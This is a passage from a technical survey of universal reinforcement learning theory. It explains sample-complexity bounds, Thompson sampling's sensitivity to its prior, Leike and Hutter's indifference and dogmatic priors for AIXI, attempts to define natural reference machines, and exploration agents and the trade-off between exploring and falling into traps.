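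Hutter states that the argument requires someone to prove, ensure or assume that the early history contains the information. As in prediction, the user cannot check this, because μ is unknown. The information must also arrive in time, and in HeavenHell the agent learns which environment it is in only after it has made its one choice.

### A learner for any finite list

In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) study what an agent can achieve if it knows that the true environment is one of N given environments. These can be of any kind, and their responses may depend on the whole history. The paper's agent, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), uses no prior weights.

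MERL starts with the whole list of environments and narrows it. At each step it takes the policies that are best in at least one remaining environment and finds the one whose value differs most between two of those environments. If the difference is larger than a set threshold, MERL follows this policy for a fixed number of steps, long enough to collect nearly all of the discounted reward, and compares the reward it received with the values forecast by the two environments. It removes an environment when the total error of its forecasts is larger than chance would explain. If each of these policies has roughly the same value in all the remaining environments, MERL takes the action that is best in the first of them, which must then be nearly best in the true one.

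The test uses total rewards because it cannot count how often each action in a given state leads to each outcome, as algorithms for simpler environments do. In a general environment, the state is the entire history, and no history occurs twice.

Lattimore and colleagues measure success by sample complexity. They count the steps at which the agent's value falls short of the best value available from that point by more than ε, and look for a limit on this count that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For MERL, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the limit is

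N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²( N / (δε(1 − γ)) ).

In this formula, values are not scaled to lie between 0 and 1 but can reach 1/(1 − γ).

The constants in the proof are so large that, for 1,000 environments, γ = 0.99, a permitted shortfall of 10% of the maximum value and 95% confidence, the limit exceeds 10^16 steps. A predictor with a list of 1,000 equally weighted deterministic sequences makes at most nine wrong guesses.

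A cleverer proof might reduce the constants, but not the factor N. Lattimore and colleagues construct a list of N environments with N actions, in which a different action has a slight advantage in each environment. Chance hides the advantage, so the agent needs many tries to detect it, and it has to test all the actions. From known results on such problems, they conclude that no agent can have a limit below the order of

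N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ).

The two formulas differ only in their logarithmic factors. OnlyOne is the easier version of this problem because a single try shows whether an action is the right one.

Many lists are much easier than this worst case. One example is the class of environments with a fixed number of states, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. If an agent treats each environment as a separate entry, the limit grows exponentially with the number of states. Algorithms designed for this class need a number of steps that grows at most with the square of that number, because anything the agent learns about one state applies to a large part of the list at once, like a "too high" or "too low" answer in OnlyOne.

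The result extends to some infinite lists of environments. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value that any policy can have in them after any history. If the list can be divided into a finite number N of groups, each containing only environments within ε of a central one, a version of MERL has a similar limit, with this N in the formula. If no finite number of groups is enough, there is in general no limit.

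The computable environments have no such cover, and no single limit can hold for all of them. For any deterministic policy and any number T, however large, we can list the actions the policy takes during T steps without reward and build an environment that gives reward 0 for exactly these actions and 1 for any others. This environment is computable because a finite table defines it, and the policy earns no reward in it for T steps.

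A sequence can likewise contradict a predictor's first T guesses, but such a sequence must be complex, and the predictor's bound may grow with K(μ). For agents, Lattimore and Hutter's theorem about deterministic policies rules out even bounds that depend on the environment. For every such policy and every ε below 1/4, there is a computable environment in which the expected number of steps with a shortfall above ε is infinite. The theorem does not apply to the limit of 1/w_μ derived above because that limit assumes that some action always earns the full reward, so the agent can recognize a mistake from any lower reward. Without that assumption, an agent that always receives 0.5 may never learn that it could have earned more.

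MERL's guarantee also doesn't protect against traps. Sample complexity compares the agent with the best it can still do after its own history, so in hell, where all actions are equally bad, no further step counts as a shortfall. In HeavenHell, MERL may go straight to hell with only one step counted against it. Lattimore and colleagues observe that for some unrealistic lists, an agent could keep its count low by deliberately jumping into a trap, which they regard as a failure of the criterion.

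### Thompson sampling with little weight on the truth

The prior can cause long delays even without traps or a large number of actions. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. In Thompson sampling, a widely used Bayesian method for such problems, the agent draws one hypothesis at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the current weights, and takes the action that is best under that hypothesis.

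Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study how the regret over T steps depends on p, the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Regret here is the undiscounted sum of lost rewards. They prove their main result for two actions and two hypotheses, on the assumption that no single reward is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other by more than a fixed factor. For small p, the worst-case regret is of order

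√(T/p).

Each reward is at most 1, so the regret over T steps can never exceed T. Ignoring constants, the bound is below T only when T is larger than 1/p, so it is uninformative for the first 1/p steps. For p = 2^-20, that is about a million steps, and the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 per step only after about 100 million steps.

Liu and Li prove that the regret can be this large using a problem that shows where 1/p comes from. Action 1 pays 1 with probability ½ + Δ under the true hypothesis and ½ − Δ under the false one. Action 2 pays 1 with probability ½ under both. An agent that draws the false hypothesis takes action 2, which reveals nothing about which is true. At the start, it draws the true hypothesis, and so takes the informative action 1, only once in 1/p steps on average.

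Suppose Δ = 0.1 and p = 2^-20. Doubling the weight of the true hypothesis typically takes about nine tries of action 1. The agent needs about nine million steps to make those tries, and it loses 0.1 at nearly every one of them. Later doublings take fewer steps, because the agent draws the true hypothesis more often. An observer who saw the result of action 1 at every step would give the two hypotheses about equal weight after about 170 steps.

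Liu and Li prove that the lower bound of order √(T/p) also holds for some problems with two actions and longer lists of hypotheses. Their best upper bound for longer lists is weaker, of order √T/p. They suspect that √(T/p) is the correct order there too, but do not prove it.

A large prior weight on the true hypothesis lowers the regret. With two hypotheses, when the true one has prior weight p close to 1, the regret is of order √((1 − p)T), so a weight of 99% brings it down to about a tenth of √T.

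*Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) shows that Thompson sampling's regret over T steps with N actions, averaged over the prior, is at most 14√(TN), whatever the prior is. With two actions and a million steps, the limit is about 19,800, or 0.02 per step. To get a bound for one particular hypothesis, one has to divide the bound on the average by that hypothesis's prior weight, as in Li and Teng's bound for approximate predictors. For a weight of 2^-20, the result is about 20 billion, which is too large to be informative for a run of a million steps.

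With only two actions, the dependence on 1/p is a weakness of Thompson sampling and not of the problem. Liu and Li compare it with EXP4, an algorithm that also assigns weights to hypotheses but is not Bayesian. Its regret is of order

NTγ′ + ln(1/p)/γ′,

where γ′ is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how often it acts at random. They choose a setting that also exploits good priors, and EXP4 then depends on p about as strongly as Thompson sampling. But with γ′ = 1/√T and two actions, the same formula gives √T · (2 + ln(1/p)), which contains only the logarithm of 1/p. For p = 2^-20 and a million steps, this is about 16,000, compared with a million for √(T/p).

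Random actions do little harm when there are only two to choose from, but OnlyOne has a million. Even with the best setting, the EXP4 formula stays above T for the first 58 million steps.

### What ten more bits cost

The table compares a true environment with a prior weight of 2^-20 to one with a weight of 2^-30. The MERL row assumes a list of 1/w_μ environments and sets everything in its formula except N log² N to one. The Thompson sampling row leaves out constants.

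| Problem | Quantity | Weight 2^-20 | Weight 2^-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a deterministic sequence | most wrong guesses | 20 | 30 |
| OnlyOne | most failed tries | 1,048,575 | 1,073,741,823 |
| MERL | steps with a shortfall | 2 · 10^8 | 4.6 · 10^11 |
| Thompson sampling, two actions | steps before the bound rules anything out | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |

Changing the reference machine through an interpreter of c bits adds at most c to the predictor's bound, but it can multiply a bound of order 1/w_μ by 2^c. For the 124-bit interpreter for combinatory logic, that factor is about 2 · 10^37.

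If a new machine reduces all the weights by the same factor, as padding the programs does, the agent acts exactly as before. But if the machine changes the weights relative to each other, it can change what the agent tries, and therefore what the agent learns. In the example with two buttons, an agent that gives the better button a weight of 2% tries it at once and earns the full reward from then on. If the weight is 0.5%, a difference of two bits, the agent never tries that button.

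## How badly can a universal prior make AIXI behave?

For any computable policy, however poor, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects the policy to keep yielding a little reward. Leike and Hutter prove this in their 2015 paper. They also prove that for agents with a limited lifetime, some universal prior makes every action look equally good. Hutter had written ten years earlier that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, as Leike recalls in his thesis.

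### A prior that makes every action look the same

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps, meaning that it gives no weight to rewards after step m. Let U be an ordinary reference machine that reads a program and the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. Leike and Hutter build a machine V that uses the first m bits of its program as a key, s, and runs the rest of the program on U. At each step where the key has a 1, V flips the agent's action before passing it to U. If the agent's actions are 011 and the key is 110, U receives 101. V is universal for the same reason as the xor machine for prediction, which scrambled the output rather than the actions.

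Now feed V with coin flips. The random key makes each action that reaches U equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the agent did. Write a for the agent's m actions and e for the m observations and rewards that follow. Then

ξ_V(e | a) = 2^-m Σ_s ξ_U(e | a xor s) = 2^-m Σ_b ξ_U(e | b),

where s and b both run over all strings of length m. The second step works because a xor s takes every possible value exactly once as s runs through all the keys. The last expression does not contain a, so the agent's actions make no difference to the rewards it expects, and every policy is optimal under this prior. With m = 1, for example, suppose that U gives a reward with probability 0.9 after action 0 and 0.2 after action 1. V gives it with probability 0.55 after either.

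With more than two actions, V can number them from zero and add the key to the agent's action modulo the number of actions.

With this prior, the agent's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. If it always chooses action 0 in a tie, and only action 1 is rewarded, it will never receive a reward. Going without reward doesn't lead it to try action 1, because the prior gives any sequence of rewards the same probability whichever action the agent takes.

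Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior and concede that the machine is unnatural. The key must be as long as the agent's lifetime, so the theorem fails if the lifetime is extended without changing the machine. But the first m actions remain tied even if the lifetime is infinite, because the same substitution makes the probabilities of everything after step m independent of those actions. Someone who deployed the agent early for an m-step project would see only the tied actions.

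### The threat of hell

The second construction also works for agents that live forever, and it makes one chosen policy strictly better than the alternatives in the agent's eyes. Let π be any computable policy, ξ any universal mixture and ε a small positive number. Leike and Hutter define an environment, here called ν_π, that behaves in two ways:

- As long as every action so far is the one π would take, ν_π gives observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ.
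- From the first action that differs from π's, ν_π pays a reward of 0 forever.

The mixture ξ is itself on the agent's list of environments, and a program can check whether an action agrees with π, so ν_π is on the list too. The new prior puts most of its weight there:

ξ′ = ½ ν_π + (ε/2) ξ.

This reweighting preserves universality. After rescaling, ν_π has weight 1/(1 + ε) and the old mixture has weight ε/(1 + ε), or about 91% and 9% for ε = 0.1.

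As long as the agent follows π, no observation can change these weights. If ξ gives the next observation a probability of 0.7, so does ν_π. Bayes' rule then multiplies both weights by 0.7, and rescaling restores them to 91% and 9%.

The hell must copy the standard prior's own forecasts, so that the agent can refute it only by disobeying. A LessWrong discussion of the result, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, used a hell without this copying, which pays a fixed small reward whenever the agent outputs 0. A commenter objected that a real AIXI would soon receive some other reward and conclude that it was not in that hell.

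It remains to compare the two choices after a history h in which the agent has followed π. If it continues to follow π, both parts of the mixture expect the same value, V_ξ^π(h), so that is the least it can get by taking π's next action. If it deviates, ν_π contributes nothing, and the old mixture contributes at most its whole weight, because no value exceeds 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most

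1/(1 + ε) · 0 + ε/(1 + ε) · 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. So whenever ξ expects π to earn more than ε, π's action is the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

In his thesis, Leike adapts the proof to lists that do not contain the mixture itself. He pairs each environment on the list with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after the agent deviates. He then moves all but a fraction ε of each environment's weight to its twin. Learning doesn't help, because although the agent can find out as much about its environment as π's actions reveal, the evidence for that environment raises its twin's weight by the same factor.

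### An agent that settles for 0.3

Suppose that π earns a reward of 0.3 at every step and that some action π never takes would earn 0.9 at every step. Suppose also that the designer, perhaps unknowingly, has given the agent the dogmatic prior for π with ε = 0.1, and that the old mixture's estimate of π's value always stays above 0.1.

The agent expects about 0.3 from following π and at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, from anything else, so it never tries the better action, which would earn 0.6 more at every step. After 1,000 steps it has earned 300 instead of 900.

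A single try would rule out ν_π, because the first reward of 0.9 has probability zero under it, and only the old mixture would remain. But the agent gives a 91% chance to the hypothesis that this try would lose it every later reward, so by its own estimate it is right not to try.

The old mixture keeps a fraction ε/2 of the weight, so the change of prior raises the prediction bound by log₂(2/ε), which is 4.3 bits for ε = 0.1. The agent's actual forecasts get no worse, because ν_π and ξ, and therefore their mixture, give identical probabilities on any history that π produces. Checking the forecasts against what happened would therefore show no difference from an agent with the ordinary prior.

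| ε | Weight of ν_π | Most that a deviation can be worth | Increase in the prediction bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 | 2 bits |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.09 | 4.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.0099 | 7.6 bits |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.000999 | 11 bits |

Even ε = 0.4, a penalty of only 2.3 bits, would be enough in this example. The old mixture then has a weight of 0.4/1.4, or 29%, so if the better action can never yield more than 0.9, a deviation has a value of at most 0.26.

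### AIXI near the bottom of its own scale

Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to show that AIXI can imitate any computable policy π so closely that the two have almost the same value in every environment, including incomputable ones. They first choose a number of steps k after which the remaining rewards hardly affect the value. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, k is 459. There are only finitely many histories of up to k steps, and π has a positive expected value under ξ after each of them, so they can choose an ε smaller than all of these values. The dogmatic prior with that ε makes AIXI follow π for all k steps.

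The smallest of these values may be tiny, but we can bound it from below. For every history h, the list contains an environment that produces the observations and rewards in h and then gives reward 1 forever. This environment assigns h probability 1, so its weight after h is at least its prior weight. If the agent sees only rewards of 0 or 1, a history of 459 steps takes at most about 475 bits to describe, including its length. An ε of about 2^-475 is then small enough, up to a constant factor. So a prior that adds roughly 475 bits to the prediction bound, plus a constant, can make the agent follow π for 459 steps even if π never earns any reward.

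If the agent's lifetime is finite, π doesn't have to be computable, because a finite table can store everything π would do in that time.

These results also affect the usual measure of how good AIXI is. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI scores highest by definition, as *From AGI to ASI* points out, if AIXI and the measure use the same prior.

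Some universal priors make AIXI score almost as low as any agent can. The lowest-scoring agent plans as AIXI does but minimises reward. No computer can run this agent, but a table of its first k actions gives a computable policy with nearly the same score. A suitable dogmatic prior then makes AIXI imitate that policy.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Leike and Hutter put nearly all of the measure's weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If this environment has a weight of 99.9%, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Similarly, choosing a suitable universal prior can bring the score of any computable policy, including Leike and Hutter's example of doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum.

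The trouble comes from the prior's weights, and Pareto optimality is a standard that doesn't use them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is, even one that always takes the same action. If a rival to a policy π first differs from it after some history h, the list contains an environment that reproduces h and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it cannot do at least as well in every environment.

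Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of reference machine.

### When the agent breaks out

The dogmatic prior keeps the agent following π only while π yields enough reward. If π's rewards in the example fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the agent's estimate would fall too, and trying something else could then look better, though the theorem doesn't establish when the agent would switch. To prevent this, a designer could choose a smaller ε, and each halving would require only one more bit.

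The harm a bad prior can do also depends on the length of the planning horizon. Leike and Hutter consider a sequence prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for every correct guess, and a policy π that guesses correctly at every third step. An agent with a long horizon and a dogmatic prior for π receives an average reward of 1/3 per step, less than it would get by guessing at random. An agent that considers only the next reward avoids this problem, and Hutter had already shown that AIXI with this horizon succeeds at sequence prediction.

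This happens because the one-step agent gives up almost no reward by deviating at the steps where π is wrong. With ε = 0.1, the other guess has an expected reward of about 1/11 of the probability that it is correct, so the agent deviates once it is more than about 92% sure that π's next guess is wrong. A reward of 1 then refutes ν_π.

A short horizon does not always prevent this, because ν_π already gives reward 0 at the step where the agent deviates. In the example with reward 0.3 at every step, an agent that looks one step ahead compares 0.3 for following π with at most 0.09 for deviating, so it stays with π.

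The best-understood exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and in an ergodic one the agent can always return to any state. Hutter proved that the Bayesian agent's value converges to the optimum in every such environment with finitely many states, if the agent's planning horizon grows without limit. Leike explains that exploring the whole environment takes a fixed number of steps, which is a shrinking share of the horizon as it grows, so the agent can explore repeatedly and lose little value.

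Leike stresses that the agent's list must contain only ergodic environments. AIXI's list also contains hell, so the result doesn't cover AIXI even when the true environment is ergodic. The result also requires the growing horizon. With γ = 0.99, the time after a punishment of 1,000 steps without reward carries only 0.004% of the total weight. The threat of such a punishment therefore affects the agent's behavior almost as much as the threat of hell, even though the agent could return afterwards.

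### Could one exclude unnatural machines?

The obvious reply to Leike and Hutter is to restrict AIXI to natural reference machines, since nobody would choose a machine like theirs on purpose. They agree that theirs should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that one can choose a reference machine that makes even the standard prior, 2^-K(ν), dogmatic.

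The length of the interpreters is a more promising test. One could require that the candidate and an ordinary machine U each need few extra bits to run the other's programs. Leike and Hutter calculate upper bounds on both lengths. The table omits constants and includes a third machine from Leike's thesis.

| Prior | Extra bits for U to run the bad machine's programs | Extra bits for the bad machine to run U's programs |
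|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(PA) | 0 |

The test works well against the indifference prior with a long key, because for m = 10,000 the second length may be 10,000 bits. It is much weaker against the dogmatic prior. For ε = 0.1, the bad machine needs at most 4 extra bits to run everything U can run. In the other direction, a policy such as "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe, so most of the length is K(U), the length of the shortest program for U on U itself. The self-interpreter of binary lambda calculus suggests that K(U) is something like 232 bits. A C version of the same interpreter takes 5,200 bits, so a limit high enough to admit a common programming language would probably also admit a dogmatic machine.

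The Gödel prior, the third machine in the table, gives every environment the same weight as U does. It targets AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI, which runs only programs that come with a proof that they never overstate their own value. Before each step, Leike's machine spends some time looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. If it found one, it would print a value of 2, above the maximum of 1. Assuming that PA is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine prints what U prints. But by Gödel's theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the machine never prints a 2. No program therefore passes the check, so AIXItl has nothing to run. Comparing only the machines' outputs or weights can't reveal this defect.

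Even if interpreter length were a perfect test, someone would still have to choose the reference machine U. If the dogmatic machine is the reference instead, it needs no extra bits to run its own programs, and U is the machine that needs an interpreter. Leike and Hutter remark that the test just replaces the choice of one machine with the choice of another.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid naming a reference machine. He starts from a string s of a million random bits and two machines. The natural one has no short program for s, so random input makes it print s with a probability of about 2^-1,000,000. The other prints s if its input is 0, and if the input starts with 1, it runs the natural machine on the rest, so random input makes it print s with a probability of at least 1/2. It needs only one extra bit to imitate the natural machine, while the natural machine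 needs about a million to imitate it. Müller reasoned that unnatural machines are perhaps the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate.

His method is a random walk over machines. Each step feeds the current machine one random bit. After reading it, the machine may treat the rest of its input as a different machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, each machine's frequency would measure how natural it is, and nobody would have to choose a preferred machine.

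Müller proves that no such frequencies exist for the set of all universal machines. He constructs an infinite series of machines in which the walk moves from each machine to the next with a probability that quickly approaches one along the series, so the walk can continue down the series and never return. He compares these machines to a computer virus because each one mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

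His second proof uses a symmetry. Renaming every machine's output strings in the same computable way, such as by swapping all zeros and ones, doesn't change which machines imitate which. A string and its new name must therefore have the same long-run probability. But different renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others. These would all have the same probability, which would have to be zero because probabilities can't add up to more than one.

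On some smaller sets of machines, the walk does settle to stable frequencies. However, for every such set, renaming the outputs produces others that are just as natural. Even within one set, a dogmatic machine may not be less frequent than an ordinary one. Müller proves that the frequency of a machine D divided by that of a machine C is between 2^-k and 2^j, where C needs k extra bits to imitate D and D needs j extra bits to imitate C. If D is dogmatic, C is ordinary and j = 4, the bound allows D to be up to 16 times as frequent as C.

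Müller believes that all other attempts must fail too. In his example, two people describe the same box of gas. One records the positions of the particles first and then the velocities, the other does the reverse, and the complexity of the state depends on the format. His theorems cover only the random walk, so he has not proved the general claim, but his argument for it is hard to refute. His later paper, *Law without law* (2017), fixes an arbitrary universal machine.

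A more modest idea is to require some fairness of the prior without singling out one prior. Leike mentions the symmetric priors of Legg and Joel Veness, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. One can build such a prior by giving every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which each reward r becomes 1 − r.

Symmetry weakens the dogmatic prior but does not eliminate it. If ξ is symmetric and π ignores rewards, for instance by always pressing the left button, then the mirror image of ν_π also copies ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 1 forever after a deviation. With equal weights on ν_π and its mirror image and ε = 0.1, a deviation is worth between 0.45 and 0.55. The agent that earns 0.3 will now try the other action, but an agent that earns 0.7 will not, even if the other action would earn 1.

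### A failure under every universal prior

Even a perfect definition of naturalness would not guarantee that AIXI becomes optimal in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau proved in papers of 2010 and 2013 that, whatever universal prior AIXI has, it fails to become optimal in some computable environment. Unlike Leike and Hutter, who choose a prior that makes AIXI follow a bad policy, Orseau takes the prior as given and chooses an environment where the resulting agent does not become optimal.

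Leike's version of the proof starts with an environment μ that offers two actions. One gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The other, the exploratory action, starts a stretch without reward and then returns the agent to where it was. A stretch entered at step t is long enough that the rewards after it carry at most 1/t of the total discount weight, so later stretches are longer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, exploring at step 100 leads to 459 steps without reward, and exploring at step 10,000 leads to 917.

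Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in μ. Each time it did so, the value of its own policy would be at most 1/t, which tends to zero. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so the value it expects at those moments would also tend to zero. But μ alone contributes at least w_μ/2 to the expected value of staying with the first action, because μ is deterministic and so its current weight never falls below w_μ. AIXI would therefore eventually explore when it expected more from staying, which contradicts the assumption that it maximises expected value. So there is a step t₀ after which AIXI never explores.

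In a new environment that matches μ up to t₀, the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 forever after that. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments, and it does not explore again, so it receives 0.5 at every step when it could receive 1. This shortfall of 0.5 never shrinks, so the agent does not converge to the optimum, even on average over time.

Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The agent stops exploring when it expects exploration to lose more reward than it gains. This is reasonable given its beliefs, but the agent then misses any later change. The prior weight influences how long this takes. The contradiction in the proof requires t > 2/w_μ, so for w_μ = 2^-20 it does not arise before about step 2.1 million. An agent with a dogmatic prior may never explore at all.

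### Work since 2025

Recent papers have not produced a universal prior that avoids these failures. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, co-authored by Hutter, still lists the dogmatic prior as a reason AIXI need not become optimal, and suggests adding exploration to the agent instead of fixing the prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward and remarks that objective guarantees of optimality or convergence are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in so many kinds of environment.

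*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses the fear of hell for safety. Its agent has a prior so broad that the agent can never rule out that an event it has not yet seen will bring the lowest possible reward from then on. This makes the agent cautious in unfamiliar situations, where a mentor can take over. The dogmatic prior works in a similar way, but here the mentor can show the agent what happens when it departs from its habits. The agent's performance guarantee still depends on w_μ.

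*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) questions the practice of judging an agent by its own prior. It argues that a prior the designer builds into the agent is part of what is being evaluated, so the evaluation should instead use the uncertainty of the designer or a third party.

In the example with rewards of 0.3 and 0.9, the agent's policy is optimal under its own prior but may not be under the designer's. Suppose the designer thinks the untried action is equally likely to give a reward of 0.9 or 0, and knows that trying it once does no lasting harm. With γ = 0.99, a policy that tries the action once and then keeps whichever action is better has an expected value of about 0.6 under the designer's prior, while the agent's policy has a value of 0.3.

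## Which changes to the agent restore a guarantee, and at what price?

An agent that explores enough can approach the best available value in every computable environment, but this is guaranteed only in the limit, and the agent has to keep trying actions that it expects to be ruinous. An agent that can ask a mentor to act in its place can have a guarantee against disasters from its first step, but only if its designer sets a threshold below a prior weight that nobody knows.

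### Exploring on purpose

Occasional random actions are not enough to restore a guarantee. Suppose an agent acts at random with probability 1/t at step t, and one action gives a reward only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the agent may never discover the reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use a similar example to explain why agents need more elaborate exploration in general environments.

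BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Leike later revised, explores to gain information. It calculates how much it expects its weights to shift, in relative entropy, if it follows the most informative policy for the next stretch of steps. If the expected shift exceeds a threshold, it follows that policy for the whole stretch. Otherwise it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. The prior's entropy, which is the average of log(1/w_ν) over the prior, must be finite. The agent then has only a finite amount of information to gain, so it explores less often over time even though the threshold falls.

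BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that its shortfall from the best available value, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero with probability one. A related agent, Inq, explores at random, with a probability that depends on the expected information gain. With geometric discounting, Inq's shortfall itself, not only its average, goes to zero with probability one. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem covers only deterministic policies, so it doesn't apply to Inq.

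Thompson sampling also works outside bandit problems if the agent follows each policy for long enough. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) have the agent draw an environment according to its current weights and follow the best policy for that environment until nearly all of the discount weight has passed, then draw again. They prove that the expected shortfall goes to zero. The weight of the true environment never vanishes, so the agent keeps drawing it, and it also tests any false environment in which the best policy would earn more reward.

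Thompson sampling weakens the effect of a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, AIXI may never leave the chosen policy, but Thompson sampling draws some other environment about once in eleven draws, and the best policy there will usually be different. If each draw lasts 459 steps, as it does for γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the agent first departs from the chosen policy after about 5,000 steps on average. A more extreme prior delays this further. Leike and colleagues point out that a prior with nearly all its weight on the mixture ξ makes Thompson sampling act like a Bayes-optimal agent most of the time.

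Their bandit example shows how much reward exploration can lose in the short run. One arm always gives a reward slightly below 1, and exactly one of n other arms gives 1, while the rest give 0. If the safe arm gives 0.995 and n is 1,000, an agent that maximises expected value with γ = 0.99 stays with the safe arm and loses 5 over 1,000 steps, compared with always choosing the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one and loses about 500. The safe policy would take 100,000 steps to lose as much.

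Peter Sunehag and Hutter proposed optimism, which makes the agent follow the policy with the highest value in any environment still on its list. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves asymptotic optimality for finite and compact lists. It also bounds the number of steps with a large shortfall in deterministic environments, but leaves finite bounds for random environments to future work.

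A short argument gives a bound of this kind for N deterministic environments. The agent acts as if it were in the environment where the most reward is available, until an observation refutes that environment. If no refutation comes within the next H steps, where γ^H is at most ε, the agent receives nearly all the reward available in that environment, and at least as much is available there as in the true one. So every step with a shortfall above ε comes at most H steps before a refutation. Only N − 1 environments are false, so there are at most (N − 1)H such steps. For N = 2^20, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 480 million steps.

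| Agent | What goes to zero | Finite-time bound |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | the average shortfall over all steps so far | none known |
| Inq | the shortfall | none known |
| Thompson sampling | the expected shortfall | none known |
| Optimism, finite or compact lists | the shortfall | for deterministic environments |

When Cohen and Hutter wrote *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), they knew of no finite performance bound for agents in general environments, apart from bounds on on-policy prediction. Leike and colleagues think that a concrete convergence rate is probably impossible for such a large class of environments. Leike's thesis describes a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that is closer to computable than AIXI, because a program can approximate it by successive corrections. Leike proves that no program can approximate AIXI this way.

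### When the agent can recover

Regret counts what the agent has already lost, which asymptotic optimality ignores, so an agent in a trap accumulates regret forever. To limit regret, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. Suppose one agent follows the optimal policy up to step t and another follows the worst possible policy. In a recoverable environment, the difference between the best values available to them at step t goes to zero as t grows.

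If an agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in such an environment, its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. This result requires that the discount weights be positive and never increase, and that the planning horizon grow more slowly than time.

The horizon also has to grow for most environments to count as recoverable. With γ = 0.99, if repairing a mistake takes 100 steps without reward, the agent loses 63% of the available value, whether the mistake happens at step one or step one million. Leike and colleagues suggest discount weights proportional to e^(−√t)/√t instead. With these weights, the loss is about 39% at step 10,000 and 5% at step one million. With a growing horizon, every environment with finitely many states is recoverable if the agent can always return to the states that matter.

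The theorem gives no rate, so this standard too allows an agent to waste its first million steps.

### What exploration can destroy

The same exploration becomes dangerous where mistakes are permanent. Leike and colleagues concede that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any trap might hide a large reward. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability one.

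An event is accessible if the agent has infinitely many recognisable opportunities to cause it, and at each one some fixed computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause it with at least some fixed probability. The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value cannot come arbitrarily close to 1, because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum has no reason to look for more.

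The proof considers an agent that tries some policy only a limited number of times, say 50, despite having endless opportunities. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the 51st try and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that try, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. In the second one it keeps falling short of the best available value, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable policy infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these policies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent on each try, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.0045% chance of surviving 10,000.

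The agent can avoid destruction only if its opportunities to destroy itself run out. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital whose carers have taken away even the pens. The term suits an agent with wide powers in the real world, but not a chess program, which also can't destroy itself.

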